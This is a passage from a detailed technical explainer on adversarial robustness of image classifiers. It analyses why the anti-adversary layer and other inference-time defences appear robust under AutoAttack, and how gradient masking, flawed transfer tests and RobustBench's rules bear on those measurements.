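The average gain was about 19 points. On CIFAR-100, the layer raised ImageNet-Pre from 28.96% to 40.68% and AWP from 29.15% to 39.57%, an average gain of about 11 points. The largest loss of clean accuracy was just under one point, for ImageNet-Pre on CIFAR-100.

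These gains are very large for the field. If AWP's true robust accuracy with the layer were 79.21%, a network from 2020 would beat the current RobustBench leader by more than five points, using five passes per input.

The layer improved AWP's accuracy under attack across a wide range of settings. With two steps, Alfarra and colleagues tried values of α from 8/255 to 0.3, and the layer always added at least 10 points. A single step of 0.15 raised accuracy to 74.47%, and a single step of 10/255 raised it to 68.57%. Accuracy kept rising as they increased the number of steps, K, to five. They take this as support for their hypothesis that a layer which solves its optimisation problem better gives a more robust classifier. However, the same pattern would appear if extra steps made adversarial examples harder for AutoAttack to find without removing them.

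### Attackers who see only the outputs

Alfarra and colleagues argue that researchers should test a defence against attackers with every level of access, from those who can only send queries to those who know exactly how the defence works. They consider the last kind the least realistic. Companies that offer image classification online generally keep their models secret, so an attacker may see only the outputs. The companies may then have little interest in a worst-case figure. If two classifiers do equally well in the worst case, Alfarra and colleagues suggest choosing the one that holds up better against black-box attacks.

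Their most striking black-box results are for ordinary networks with no adversarial training. They tested these networks with Bandits and NES, two score-based attacks that estimate the gradient from many queries. They compared the layer with Small Noise Defense (SND), which Byun, Go and Kim proposed in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (2021). SND adds a little random noise to every input, which takes one line of code. For these tests, Alfarra and colleagues reduced α to 0.01, or less than three brightness levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 queries per attack.

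| Test | No defence | SND | Anti-adversary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Bandits | 17.2 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 4.8 | 25.5 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet, clean | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet, Bandits | 58.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet, NES | 21.0 | 60.2 | 66.0 |

With the layer in place, the Bandits attack did slightly worse with 10,000 queries than with 5,000. Accuracy under attack rose from 85.5% to 86.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 74.4% on ImageNet. These differences are only nine images on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, but the extra queries did not help the attack.

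The layer also works better than SND on adversarially trained networks. SND lowered AWP's clean accuracy from 88.25% to 70.03% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 27.04%. The anti-adversary layer raised AWP's accuracy from 71.5% to 87.4% against Bandits and from 80.1% to 86.9% against NES.

The results for decision-based attacks are much less convincing. The appendix to *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* reports that, on 100 images, the layer raised AWP's accuracy from 85% to 86% against one such attack, a gain of one image, and left it at 86% against another. Both attacks were also far too weak to be informative, since AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of AWP alone to 60.53%. Croce and colleagues later ran a stronger decision-based attack and found no benefit from the layer.

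Making an attacker send more queries can still be worthwhile. Guo and colleagues point out that queries take time and cost money, and that a service can limit how many it accepts. In 2019 Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 images, so SimBA's median of 944 queries would cost about $1.40. A tenfold increase would raise that to only about $14 per image, but it would matter much more under a strict query limit. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of many black-box attacks, found that inference-time defences mainly increase the number of queries, whereas adversarial training makes attacks succeed less often.

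That benefit depends on the attacker having to use the defended classifier to search for an adversarial example. Alfarra and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box attacks, but their black-box experiments test only query-based attacks. The five robust networks they defended have published weights, so an attacker who guesses which network a service uses can search on a private copy without the layer, then send the service a single adversarial image.

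## Why the adversarial examples stay where they are

If an attacker has already changed a network's prediction, the anti-adversary layer makes the network more confident in the wrong class. Croce and colleagues conclude that the layer doesn't change the base classifier's decision boundary, and that any measured gain in robustness must come from making attacks fail.

### From higher confidence to identical labels

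The argument has three steps:

1. For every input x, attacked or clean, T lowers the loss for the class that f predicts at x.
2. Lowering this loss leaves the predicted class unchanged, so f(T(x)) and f(x) give the same label.
3. Whether an input is an adversarial example depends only on labels. If g and f give the same label everywhere, they have the same adversarial examples.

The conclusion holds for any ε, any distance measure and any size of counter-perturbation, because the labels agree on every possible input.

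With two classes, step 2 follows from any fall in the loss, because the predicted class already has a probability of at least one half, but with more classes it can fail. Suppose f gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and T changes these to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The loss for the first class falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but the predicted label changes to the second class. The label is certain to stay the same if the originally predicted class has a probability above one half after T is applied, which means a loss below about 0.69.

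### Upper bound, lower bound or both

If every input that fools f also fools g, then g's robust accuracy is no higher than f's, and if the converse holds, it is no lower. When T preserves labels, both conditions hold, so the two accuracies are equal.

Alfarra and colleagues accept that any input that fools f also fools g. This makes f's robust accuracy an upper bound on g's worst-case robust accuracy, but *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* concludes from it that g's is "lower bounded by the robust accuracy of the base classifier". A lower bound requires the converse, that any input that fools g also fools f. If both are true, the layer does not improve worst-case robust accuracy.

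The wording matters because a lower bound suggests that the layer can only help. Alfarra and colleagues recommend the layer as a valuable addition to robust models and elsewhere mention "worst-case robustness improvements under adaptive attacks", but their argument does not support any such improvement.

The upper bound also applies to measured figures. Without the layer, AutoAttack reduced the AWP network's accuracy to 60.53%. If the layer preserves labels, the true robust accuracy with the layer is also at most 60.53%, whatever AutoAttack measures for the two together. The reported figure with the layer is 79.21%, a difference of 1,868 of the 10,000 test images. For roughly that many images, AutoAttack found an adversarial example on the base classifier but not on the defended version.

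### An example on a line

Suppose the input is a single number x, and the classifier has one logit, 40x. It predicts class 1 when x is positive and class 0 when x is negative. The clean input is 0.3, which belongs to class 1, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.5. The layer has its usual settings of K = 2 and α = 0.15.

The attacker acts before the layer does, and can move the clean input from 0.3 to −0.2. The classifier predicts class 0 there, so both steps of the layer lower the loss for class 0 and move the input to −0.5, further inside the wrong class. The intuition behind the defence would hold if the attacker had to start from 0.6, where the layer moves the clean input. The lowest point within reach would then be 0.1, and the prediction would still be right.

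| Input | Label from f | Position after the layer | Label from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (clean) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |
| −0.2 (attacked) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The layer adds 0.3 to every positive input and subtracts 0.3 from every negative one. The boundary stays at zero, so the adversarial examples for the clean input are the negative numbers down to −0.2, with or without the layer. A larger α or K would only push −0.2 further in the wrong direction. The layer changes the classifier's confidence because it leaves no input within 0.3 of the boundary, and this affects any attack that relies on the loss.

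### When a step changes the label

In a real network, a step can cross a boundary by accident. If the loss is smooth, a signed gradient step of size α satisfies

loss after ≤ loss before − α‖∇L‖₁ + ½ nMα².

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and n and M are defined as in the SimBA theorem. For a small step, the α term outweighs the α² term, so the loss must fall. Once α exceeds 2‖∇L‖₁/(nM), the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall, and the step may overshoot.

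Suppose class 1 covered only the numbers between 0 and 0.1. A step of 0.15 from 0.02 towards the middle of that region would overshoot it and land at 0.17. Because the pseudo-label stays fixed, a second step would return to 0.02. The layer would therefore change the label if it took one step but not if it took two.

Some of the clean-accuracy figures of Alfarra and colleagues fit this pattern. With a single step of 0.15, all four CIFAR-10 networks they tested lost between 0.05 and 0.21 points of clean accuracy. A single step of 10/255 changed none of the four figures. With two steps of 0.15, three of the networks were back at their original accuracy, and the fourth was 0.03 points below. On CIFAR-100, however, a second step increased the ImageNet-Pre network's loss in accuracy from 0.13 points to 0.95. These are net changes, so some label changes may have cancelled out.

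Croce and colleagues also noticed that the boundary sometimes moves. They attribute this to numerical inaccuracies, describe it as rare, and report that it disappears when the layer takes smaller steps. Accidental crossings are a poor basis for a defence because they can spoil correct predictions as well as repair wrong ones, and the attacker needs only one point in the ball that the layer leaves misclassified.

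Label changes are much more common when the layer is used on CLIP. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) adapts the layer as a baseline for its own defence. The adapted version takes two steps to make the image more similar to the text description that already matches it best, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. This lowered average clean accuracy over 16 datasets from 61.51% to 57.35%, and clean accuracy on StanfordCars, where the classes are car models, from 52.02% to 36.21%.

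The change of objective may explain part of this. The cross-entropy loss depends on the scores of all the classes, but the adapted version raises only one similarity. An image that moves closer to the description of one car may move even closer to that of a similar car. CLIP's decision boundaries are also very near most images. In the same experiments, PGD with a limit of only 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy to 2.70%, so a counter-perturbation of 4/255 can easily cross a boundary.

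Some of these accidents undo an attack. Xing and colleagues computed adversarial examples on CLIP alone, as an attacker unaware of the defence would. The layer raised accuracy on these images from 2.70% to 12.01% when the attack limit was 1/255, but only from 0.09% to 0.53% when it was 4/255, the same as the layer's own limit. Even the larger gain does not show that CLIP with the layer has fewer adversarial examples, because nobody searched for those that the layer fails to correct or creates itself.

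### The same accuracy with and without the layer

For the adversarially trained networks that Alfarra and colleagues defended, a decision-based attack is a good check on the argument because it uses only the predicted labels. If f and g assign the same label to every input, the attack proceeds in the same way against both.

Croce and colleagues ran RayS, a decision-based attack designed for a limit on each pixel, with 10,000 queries on the AWP network and the layer's usual settings. Robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. RayS needs no gradients and no copy of the network, so even an attacker who knows nothing about the base classifier can do as well against the defended network as against the undefended one. Alfarra and colleagues had measured 86% with another decision-based attack, which Croce and colleagues suspect they used incorrectly or stopped too early.

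Croce and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They ran APGD with the cross-entropy loss on the base classifier and gave the resulting images to the defended network. The base classifier and the defended network both had a robust accuracy of 63.7%.

The table compares these results with those Alfarra and colleagues obtained by attacking each version directly. All figures are percentages for AWP on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

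| Attack | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| APGD-CE, computed on the base classifier | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| APGD-CE, computed on each version | 63.81 | 80.65 |
| AutoAttack, run on each version | 60.53 | 79.21 |

The figures in the left-hand column are for the same network, but they differ because each is an upper bound from a different attack. RayS uses only labels and finds the fewest adversarial examples. APGD-CE finds more, and AutoAttack adds those found by its other three attacks. The 63.7% from the transfer attack therefore isn't evidence that the layer adds three points to AWP's 60.53%, since APGD-CE also leaves AWP at about 63.8% without the layer.

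To tell whether a defence helps, we need to test the network with and without it under the same attack. Comparing the defended network's 66.6% under RayS with the base classifier's 60.53% under AutoAttack would show a gain of six points that comes entirely from RayS being the weaker attack.

Running the same attack is not enough to measure robustness if the defence interferes with it. The two APGD-CE rows use the same loss and the same limit, but the layer appears to add 17 points when APGD-CE attacks through it and nothing when APGD-CE runs on the base classifier. The images from the transfer attack are valid adversarial examples for the defended network too, so they count against the defence even though the direct attack failed to find them.

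### What a real gain would need

On any fixed set of inputs, a dynamic defence g is more accurate than its base classifier f if and only if the shift T changes more labels from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Robust accuracy is harder to raise, because even if T corrects 99% of the adversarial examples around an image, an attacker can still use the remaining 1%. An image on which f can be fooled becomes robust under g only if T corrects all its adversarial examples and causes no errors at the other points in its ball. To raise robust accuracy, the defence must make more images robust than it makes vulnerable.

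The pseudo-label is not enough to decide which labels to change. In the example on a line, an input of −0.2 has pseudo-label 0 whether it is a clean member of class 0 or a member of class 1 that an attacker has moved. Relabelling it as class 1 is wrong in the first case and right in the second.

Knowing where clean inputs lie would help in designing a defence. Suppose that clean members of class 1 are always at 0.3 or above, and clean members of class 0 at −0.9 or below. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can bring class 1 down to −0.2 and class 0 up to −0.4. These ranges do not overlap, so adding 0.3 to every input would lead to correct classifications for both classes. The anti-adversary layer also moves inputs by 0.3, but it takes the direction from the classifier's own prediction, which the attacker has changed.

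Purification is meant to supply this kind of knowledge through a learned model of natural images. But the knowledge doesn't have to be added at inference time. In this example, a static classifier with its boundary at −0.3 would be just as robust and would need no extra computation.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

In one theoretical case, searching around the input does correct the label. Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) studies detectors, which are classifiers that may reject an input instead of naming a class. A detector is robust around a clean image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every other image within ε of x.

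Tramèr proved that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. For an incoming image x̂, the new classifier does the following:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector names a class, it returns that class.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that image.
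3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector rejects x̂, the defence searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is still within ε of x, where the detector either rejects an image or classifies it correctly. Since the detector accepts the image found, its label is correct. The same reasoning applies if the detector accepts x̂ straight away.

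In the example on a line, a detector could accept inputs of 0.3 or more as class 1, accept inputs of −0.9 or less as class 0, and reject everything in between. This detector is robust at distance 1, so the new classifier should be robust at distance 0.5. The detector rejects the attacked input −0.2. The search covers the numbers from −0.7 to 0.3, of which the detector accepts only 0.3, so the classifier correctly returns class 1.

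Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half that number by choosing the nearest valid message.

The new classifier is a dynamic defence of the form f(T(x)), where f is the detector and T is the search. Unlike the anti-adversary layer, it can overturn the label of an attacked image, because the detector's rejections carry information that a pseudo-label does not. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's. However, the search has to find an acceptable image whenever there is one, and nobody knows how to guarantee this for a neural network in a reasonable time.

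Tramèr also proved a result in the other direction, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector robust at distance ε. The detector rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it has a different label. Suppose it accepted a wrongly labelled input x̂ at distance ε from x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x̂, so it would have the same wrong label. But it is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right by assumption. The detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary.

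In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a practical approximation of such a detector. They replaced the exhaustive search with PGD and rejected an input if PGD could change its label within a quarter of the attacker's limit. They also trained the classifier on the incoming test images, without their labels. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they measured 73.9% robust accuracy under an attack designed for the defence. Rejecting an attacked image counted as a success, so this figure is not comparable with the robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

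AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of this kind of defence. Palumbo and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with only the rejection rule and measured 59.2% robustness under AutoAttack, but 45.8% under an attack that accounted for rejection.

Tramèr used the first theorem mainly to test whether published claims were plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79%. He examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them.

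The theorem therefore shows that unlimited search at inference time could turn a robust detector into a robust classifier, but someone must first build the detector. Tramèr doubts that computation alone can make classifiers robust, and cites evidence that they lack training data instead. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but robust accuracy is lower on new ones.

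## Why AutoAttack overestimates these defences

If the anti-adversary layer preserves labels, the base classifier's adversarial examples fool the defended network too. AutoAttack misses many of them because the attacker controls the image x, which determines the label, but the losses, gradients and scores that guide the search all come from the shifted image T(x). The layer has moved T(x) away from the decision boundary.

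### A cliff in place of a slope

In the one-dimensional example, the classifier's logit is 40x, so the cross-entropy loss for class 1 at x is log(1 + e^(−40x)). The layer moves every input 0.3 further from the boundary, so the defended classifier's loss at x is the original classifier's loss at the shifted point.

| Input x | Loss, undefended | Position after the layer | Loss, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
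| 0.3 (clean) | 0.000006 | 0.6 | 0.00000000004 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.4 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.000004 |
| −0.01 | 0.91 | −0.31 | 12.4 |
| −0.2 | 8.0 | −0.5 | 20.0 |

Without the layer, the loss rises as the input approaches the boundary and keeps rising on the other side, so an attack that follows the gradient upward will cross. With the layer, the adversarial examples start at the same place, but the loss stays below 0.00001 right up to the boundary and then jumps to about 12. At x = 0.01, the loss is about 100,000 times less steep with the layer than without it.

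Rounding may remove even the small gradient that remains. At the clean input, the defended classifier gives the true class a probability of about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The usual 32-bit format rounds this to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. Without the layer, the probability is about 0.999994, which the format can distinguish from 1, so the gradient stays nonzero.

Croce and colleagues attribute the layer's measured gains to a flat cross-entropy loss, which occurs when a classifier reports high confidence almost everywhere and causes numerical problems for PGD and for attacks that use only the scores, such as Square Attack.

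Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, the sign is still correct wherever the gradient does not round to zero, so the attack would keep moving until it passed the sharp drop. In an image, which has thousands of values, the direction can also be wrong.

### Gradients from the wrong place

To attack the defended classifier, APGD needs the gradient of f(T(x)) with respect to x. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of f at the shifted image, multiplied by the derivative of T.

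Two operations in the layer pass on no gradient because their derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The first is the argmax that picks the pseudo-label, which returns the same class until x crosses a boundary. The second is the sign function, which turns each entry of the layer's own gradient into +1 or −1, so small changes to an entry rarely affect the output. T therefore has the same derivative as adding a constant to the image, and APGD updates x using the gradient of f at T(x).

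This gradient is correct only for changes to x small enough that no sign flips, so it does not account for the jumps that flips cause. If one sign flips in one of the layer's steps, the corresponding value in the shifted image jumps by 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels, even if the attacker changed the original value by less than one level.

A small example shows how this misleads an attack. Suppose an image has only two values, a and b, and the logit is 40 · min(a, b + 0.25). The classifier predicts class 1 when the logit is positive. The clean image has a = 0.02 and b = 0, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.03, which is close to the usual 8/255. Lowering a to −0.01 fools the classifier. Without the layer, the gradient depends only on a, because a is smaller than b + 0.25, and PGD finds the adversarial example easily.

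The layer's two steps raise a to 0.17 and then to 0.32. Now b + 0.25 is the smaller, so the gradient at the shifted image depends only on b. Each kind of attack fails differently:

- APGD lowers b to −0.03 and never touches a. The defended logit falls from 10 to 8.8, which looks like progress, but the label stays the same.
- FAB divides the logit of 10 by its slope of 40 and concludes that the boundary is 0.25 away, in the direction of b. There is a misclassified image there, but it is far outside the limit. The real boundary is 0.02 away, in the direction of a.
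- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that lower the score. Lowering a from 0.02 to 0.001 takes the image almost to the boundary, but the defended logit is still exactly 10, so the attack throws the change away.

The image with a = −0.01 and b = 0 also fools the defended classifier, because the layer starts from a negative a and lowers it further. An attack would soon find this image from a random starting point or by a lucky guess, because there are only two values to search. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attack usually has to change many of them together, which it can only do if it can measure partial progress.

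Longer optimisations also make it harder to compute useful gradients. Some of the nine dynamic defences take a single gradient step, and one takes 40. Croce and colleagues point out that some steps, such as projections, may not be differentiable. Even when every step is differentiable, the gradient can vanish or explode over many iterations. An attacker can treat the optimisation as the identity on the backward pass, but this approximation tends to get worse as the number of steps grows.

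### What happened to each attack

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* gives separate results for each part of AutoAttack. The table shows the AWP network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Its clean accuracy is 88.25% with or without the layer.

| Attack | AWP alone | AWP with the layer | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 63.81 | 80.65 | 16.8 |
| APGD-DLR | 60.53 | 81.47 | 20.9 |
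| FAB | 60.98 | 87.06 | 26.1 |
| Square Attack | 66.2 | 80.7 | 14.5 |
| All four | 60.53 | 79.21 | 18.7 |

Rescaling the logits does not affect the DLR loss, so rescaling alone cannot explain the result for APGD-DLR. The layer also evaluates the logits at a different image, where the top logit is further ahead of the rest.

The gradient of DLR is a weighted sum of the logit gradients. In the earlier four-class example, with logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weights are −0.125 for the true class, +0.25 for the second class and −0.125 for the third. If the layer raises the top logit to 30 and leaves the others alone, the weights become about −0.002, +0.034 and −0.032. A sign step ignores the overall shrinkage, but the relative weights have changed too, so the attack now mainly raises the second logit relative to the third and does little to lower the true class's logit. The targeted form of DLR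 has the same weakness.

Even with a loss that lacks this flaw, the attack would compute its gradient at the shifted image. In the two-value example, the attack targets b whether it uses the logit or the cross-entropy loss.

The figures also suggest that rounding is not the main problem. If it were, APGD-DLR should do much better than APGD-CE against the layer, but it does slightly worse. Adversarially trained networks are also not usually overconfident. Croce and colleagues found that most RobustBench models trained for the usual per-pixel limit were significantly underconfident. Misdirected gradients probably explain more of the overestimate for AWP, although nobody has measured the two effects separately.

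FAB performed worst, fooling the network on 27.3% of the test images with AWP alone but only 1.2% once the layer was added. FAB depends on an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The layer can move each input value by 0.3, almost ten times the attacker's limit, so the nearest boundary probably appears much too far away.

The decision-based attack RayS left AWP at 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. Square Attack gives nearly the same accuracy on AWP alone, 66.2%, but 80.7% with the layer. The main difference is that Square Attack relies on the scores, which the layer changes, while RayS uses only the labels.

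One of two possible warning signs in these results is the gap between accuracy under the full ensemble and accuracy under its best single attack. On AWP alone, running all four attacks lowered accuracy no further than running APGD-DLR. With the layer, the ensemble lowered accuracy 1.4 points further than its best member did, and on the HYDRA network 2.4 points further. The attacks were succeeding on different images, as one would expect if their successes depended partly on luck.

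On three of the five networks, ImageNet-Pre, MART and HYDRA, Square Attack also went from the weakest of the four attacks without the layer to the strongest with it. On MART with the layer, for instance, accuracy was 78.0% under Square Attack and 80.54% under the best gradient-based attack. Carlini and colleagues had already identified a gradient-free attack beating gradient-based ones as strong evidence of gradient masking. Alfarra and colleagues present the same figures as improvements against every kind of attack.

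### Randomness

The anti-adversary layer is deterministic, but three of the nine dynamic defences have a random component, which adds another source of error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the library, that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single evaluation. For a random classifier, that evaluation gives only one of many possible outcomes.

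Suppose a defended classifier gets a certain perturbed image wrong in one run out of ten. If AutoAttack checks the image on that run, it records a success and stops working on it. The recorded robust accuracy is then lower than the classifier's usual performance on that image would suggest. But the perturbation is weak, and the classifier will probably get the saved image right if it is tested again. A longer search might have found a perturbation that works nine times out of ten. The "rand" version averages gradients over 20 runs, which gives a better direction but doesn't solve the problem of choosing which image to keep.

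### Transfer tests that use clean images

A transfer attack from the base classifier should avoid most of these problems, because AutoAttack works well on that classifier. Several papers on dynamic defences used AutoAttack this way and still reported inflated figures, because of what the library returns.

AutoAttack's code starts with a copy of the clean images and replaces each one with its adversarial version if an attack succeeds. If every attack fails, or if the classifier was wrong about the image from the start, the clean copy stays. This is harmless when researchers are measuring the robustness of the attacked classifier itself, since only the number of successes matters. In a transfer test, however, it means they test the defence mostly on clean images.

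SODEF, a defence that passes features through a differential equation, shows how large the effect can be. On the 1,000 images that Croce and colleagues used, its base classifier, a TRADES network, kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network also misclassifies about 15% of clean images, so AutoAttack returned roughly 69% of the images unchanged and perturbed only about 31%.

A test like this is almost certain to show a gain. The base classifier correctly classifies the 53.9% of images on which AutoAttack failed, and the defended classifier receives those images clean, so it will get nearly all of them right too. Any perturbed image it classifies correctly adds to its score. The result can fall below 53.9% only if the defence causes errors on clean images.

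The remedy is to keep the perturbation with the highest loss for every image, even if it did not fool the base classifier. Such a perturbation has usually brought the image close to the decision boundary, and a defence that moves the image again may push it across. Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer tests this way for SODEF, Mao and colleagues' defence (2021) and Hedge Defense (2021). Mao and colleagues' defence adjusts each image until it satisfies a learned measure of natural structure. Hedge Defense moves each image in the direction that raises the loss summed over all classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

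| Defence | Base classifier under attack | Transfer, clean image returned after a failure | Transfer, highest-loss image returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 |

When the attack was limited in how much it could change each pixel, SODEF's apparent gain of seven points became a loss of 1.7 under the corrected test. Croce and colleagues found a similar reversal when they instead limited the perturbation's overall Euclidean length to 0.5. SODEF seemed to raise accuracy from 59.1% to 66.8%, but the corrected test gave 58.2%.

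The Hedge Defense comparison isolates the fault best, because both figures come from APGD and differ in which images the library returned. For SODEF and Mao and colleagues' defence, the attacks differ as well. AutoAttack also stops perturbing an image as soon as the base classifier gets it wrong, without trying to make the classifier more confident in its error, so its successful perturbations may barely cross the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues suspect this makes them weaker when transferred.

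The last two defences still show small gains of 4.5 and 2.9 points in the corrected tests. Those gains disappeared when Croce and colleagues attacked the complete defences instead of the base classifiers.

In their original paper, Mao and colleagues reported 67.79% accuracy against AutoAttack, 64.64% against 50-step PGD and 63.83% against a 200-step attack by Carlini and Wagner. Hedge Defense also reports that PGD was often more effective than AutoAttack. But AutoAttack combines an improved PGD with three other attacks, so it should rarely be weaker than plain PGD. When it is, the most likely explanation is a fault in the test.

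### Warnings in the library and rules on the leaderboard

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to the AutoAttack library. According to Croce and colleagues, these warn users when a model breaks any of RobustBench's three restrictions, which concern zero gradients, randomness and optimisation at inference time. The checks for randomness and optimisation run on the first batch of images, before any attack starts, and print a warning without stopping the evaluation. AutoAttack then produces a robust accuracy in the usual format, and an author can publish that figure without the warning.

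At the end, the library also warns that the result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Croce and colleagues based this rule on the k-winners-take-all defence, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points. With 30 random restarts instead of one, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy from the ensemble's 18.50% to 7.40%. An attack designed for the defence had already reduced its accuracy to zero.

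RobustBench goes further than a warning and refuses models that break the restrictions. Croce and colleagues give a separate reason for each:

- A model must in general have non-zero gradients. Otherwise the gradient-based attacks are useless, and the substitutes for the missing gradients are hard to standardise.
- Its forward pass must be deterministic. A random model can change its answer to the same image from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
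- It must not have an optimisation loop in the forward pass, because differentiating through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive. Evaluators usually need a combination of losses chosen by hand for each such defence.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and in 2021 they promised to relax them if a reliable standard test appeared. They also said they might later add defences that adapt at inference time. In May 2026, their page for the RobustBench software still listed all three rules. They write there that defences that break the rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, unless they come with concrete provable guarantees.

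For each model it accepts, the leaderboard shows the accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation. Another column marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. In 2021, only the k-winners-take-all model had this mark. The maintainers also label an entry as unverified if its authors ran AutoAttack themselves and did not share the model.

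This second column of results lowers SODEF's rank on the leaderboard, which includes SODEF even though it solves a differential equation iteratively for every image. In the May 2026 list for CIFAR-10, its large base classifier ranks 11th and the version with SODEF ranks 17th, although SODEF raises clean accuracy from 92.23% to 93.73%. SODEF would have ranked fourth if the list had used only the AutoAttack figure of 71.28%.

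### Masking that the checks can miss

The rule about Square Attack works only if Square Attack itself still functions, and it is easy to build a useless defence on which Square Attack fails. FAB and Square Attack often fail on randomised defences already. Adding a component that blocks gradients to such a defence, such as one that rounds every pixel to a few fixed levels, stops both versions of APGD too, so no attack in the ensemble is left to reveal the problem. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it on the backward pass and break the defence easily.

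The library's other checks would probably catch this crude version, since it is random and has zero gradients. But gradient masking can also appear in a model with no optimisation loop, no randomness and no component that should obviously shrink the gradient. In 2024 experiments, researchers put a trained network, or front end, in front of a classifier. The combined model kept full accuracy on clean images. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, and the researchers found no numerical anomalies. Yet a variant of BPDA, which replaces the front end's gradient with a simpler one, succeeded on nearly 100% of images.

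Square Attack can expose a front end like this, but a simple ensemble that chooses at random among several such models defeated Square Attack too. The front end does no optimisation at inference time, so the problem extends beyond dynamic defences, and banning optimisation loops can't by itself guarantee that AutoAttack's figure is accurate.

Other static defences exploit the attack's objective. Some train the network to put adversarial examples in an extra dummy class. AutoAttack tries to lower the score of the true class, and this pushes the image into the dummy class, which the defence treats as a safe outcome. The gradients may be usable, but the attack has the wrong objective.

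### When an AutoAttack figure still holds

Any misclassified image that AutoAttack finds within the perturbation limit counts against a deterministic defence. Low robust accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore good evidence that such a defence is weak, even if it shifts the input at inference time.

A high robust accuracy under AutoAttack is most believable for an ordinary adversarially trained network, because the network classifies in one deterministic pass and its gradients are computed at the same image that the attacker is changing. Croce and Hein developed and tested AutoAttack mainly on models of this kind. The result is also more believable if Square Attack succeeds on almost no images that the other three attacks miss, and if attacks outside AutoAttack have not lowered the accuracy much.

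Optimisation at inference time doesn't always defeat AutoAttack's components. Another of the nine defences, by Qian and colleagues (2021), takes a single differentiable step to make the image look clean to an auxiliary network. Qian and colleagues had reported 65.07% robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues let the gradient flow through that step and ran APGD on the complete defence, using APGD's two usual losses and 100 restarts, robust accuracy fell to 12.6%. The attack needed no special design because its gradients now accounted for how the defence changed the image.

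If a defence never changes the predicted label, researchers can run AutoAttack on the base classifier and use the resulting accuracy for both the base and defended classifiers. For AWP this gives 60.53%, slightly higher than the 60.04% listed on RobustBench.

This shortcut fails for defences that can change labels, since they may correct some of the base classifier's adversarial examples and create new ones. AutoAttack can still be useful as part of a wider test of such a defence. On the large version of SODEF, accuracy was 65.02% under the corrected transfer attack. It fell to 64.20% when Croce and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it was also classified correctly under AutoAttack on the defended model. AutoAttack was much the weaker attack, but it found adversarial examples for a further 0.8% of all the images, which the transfer attack had missed.

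## Attacks designed for a defence that optimises

An adaptive attack takes account of how a particular defence works. Against a dynamic defence that shifts the image before classifying it, the attacker's main problem is finding a useful search direction. Most of the tools for this are older than the defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

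### Avoiding the optimisation

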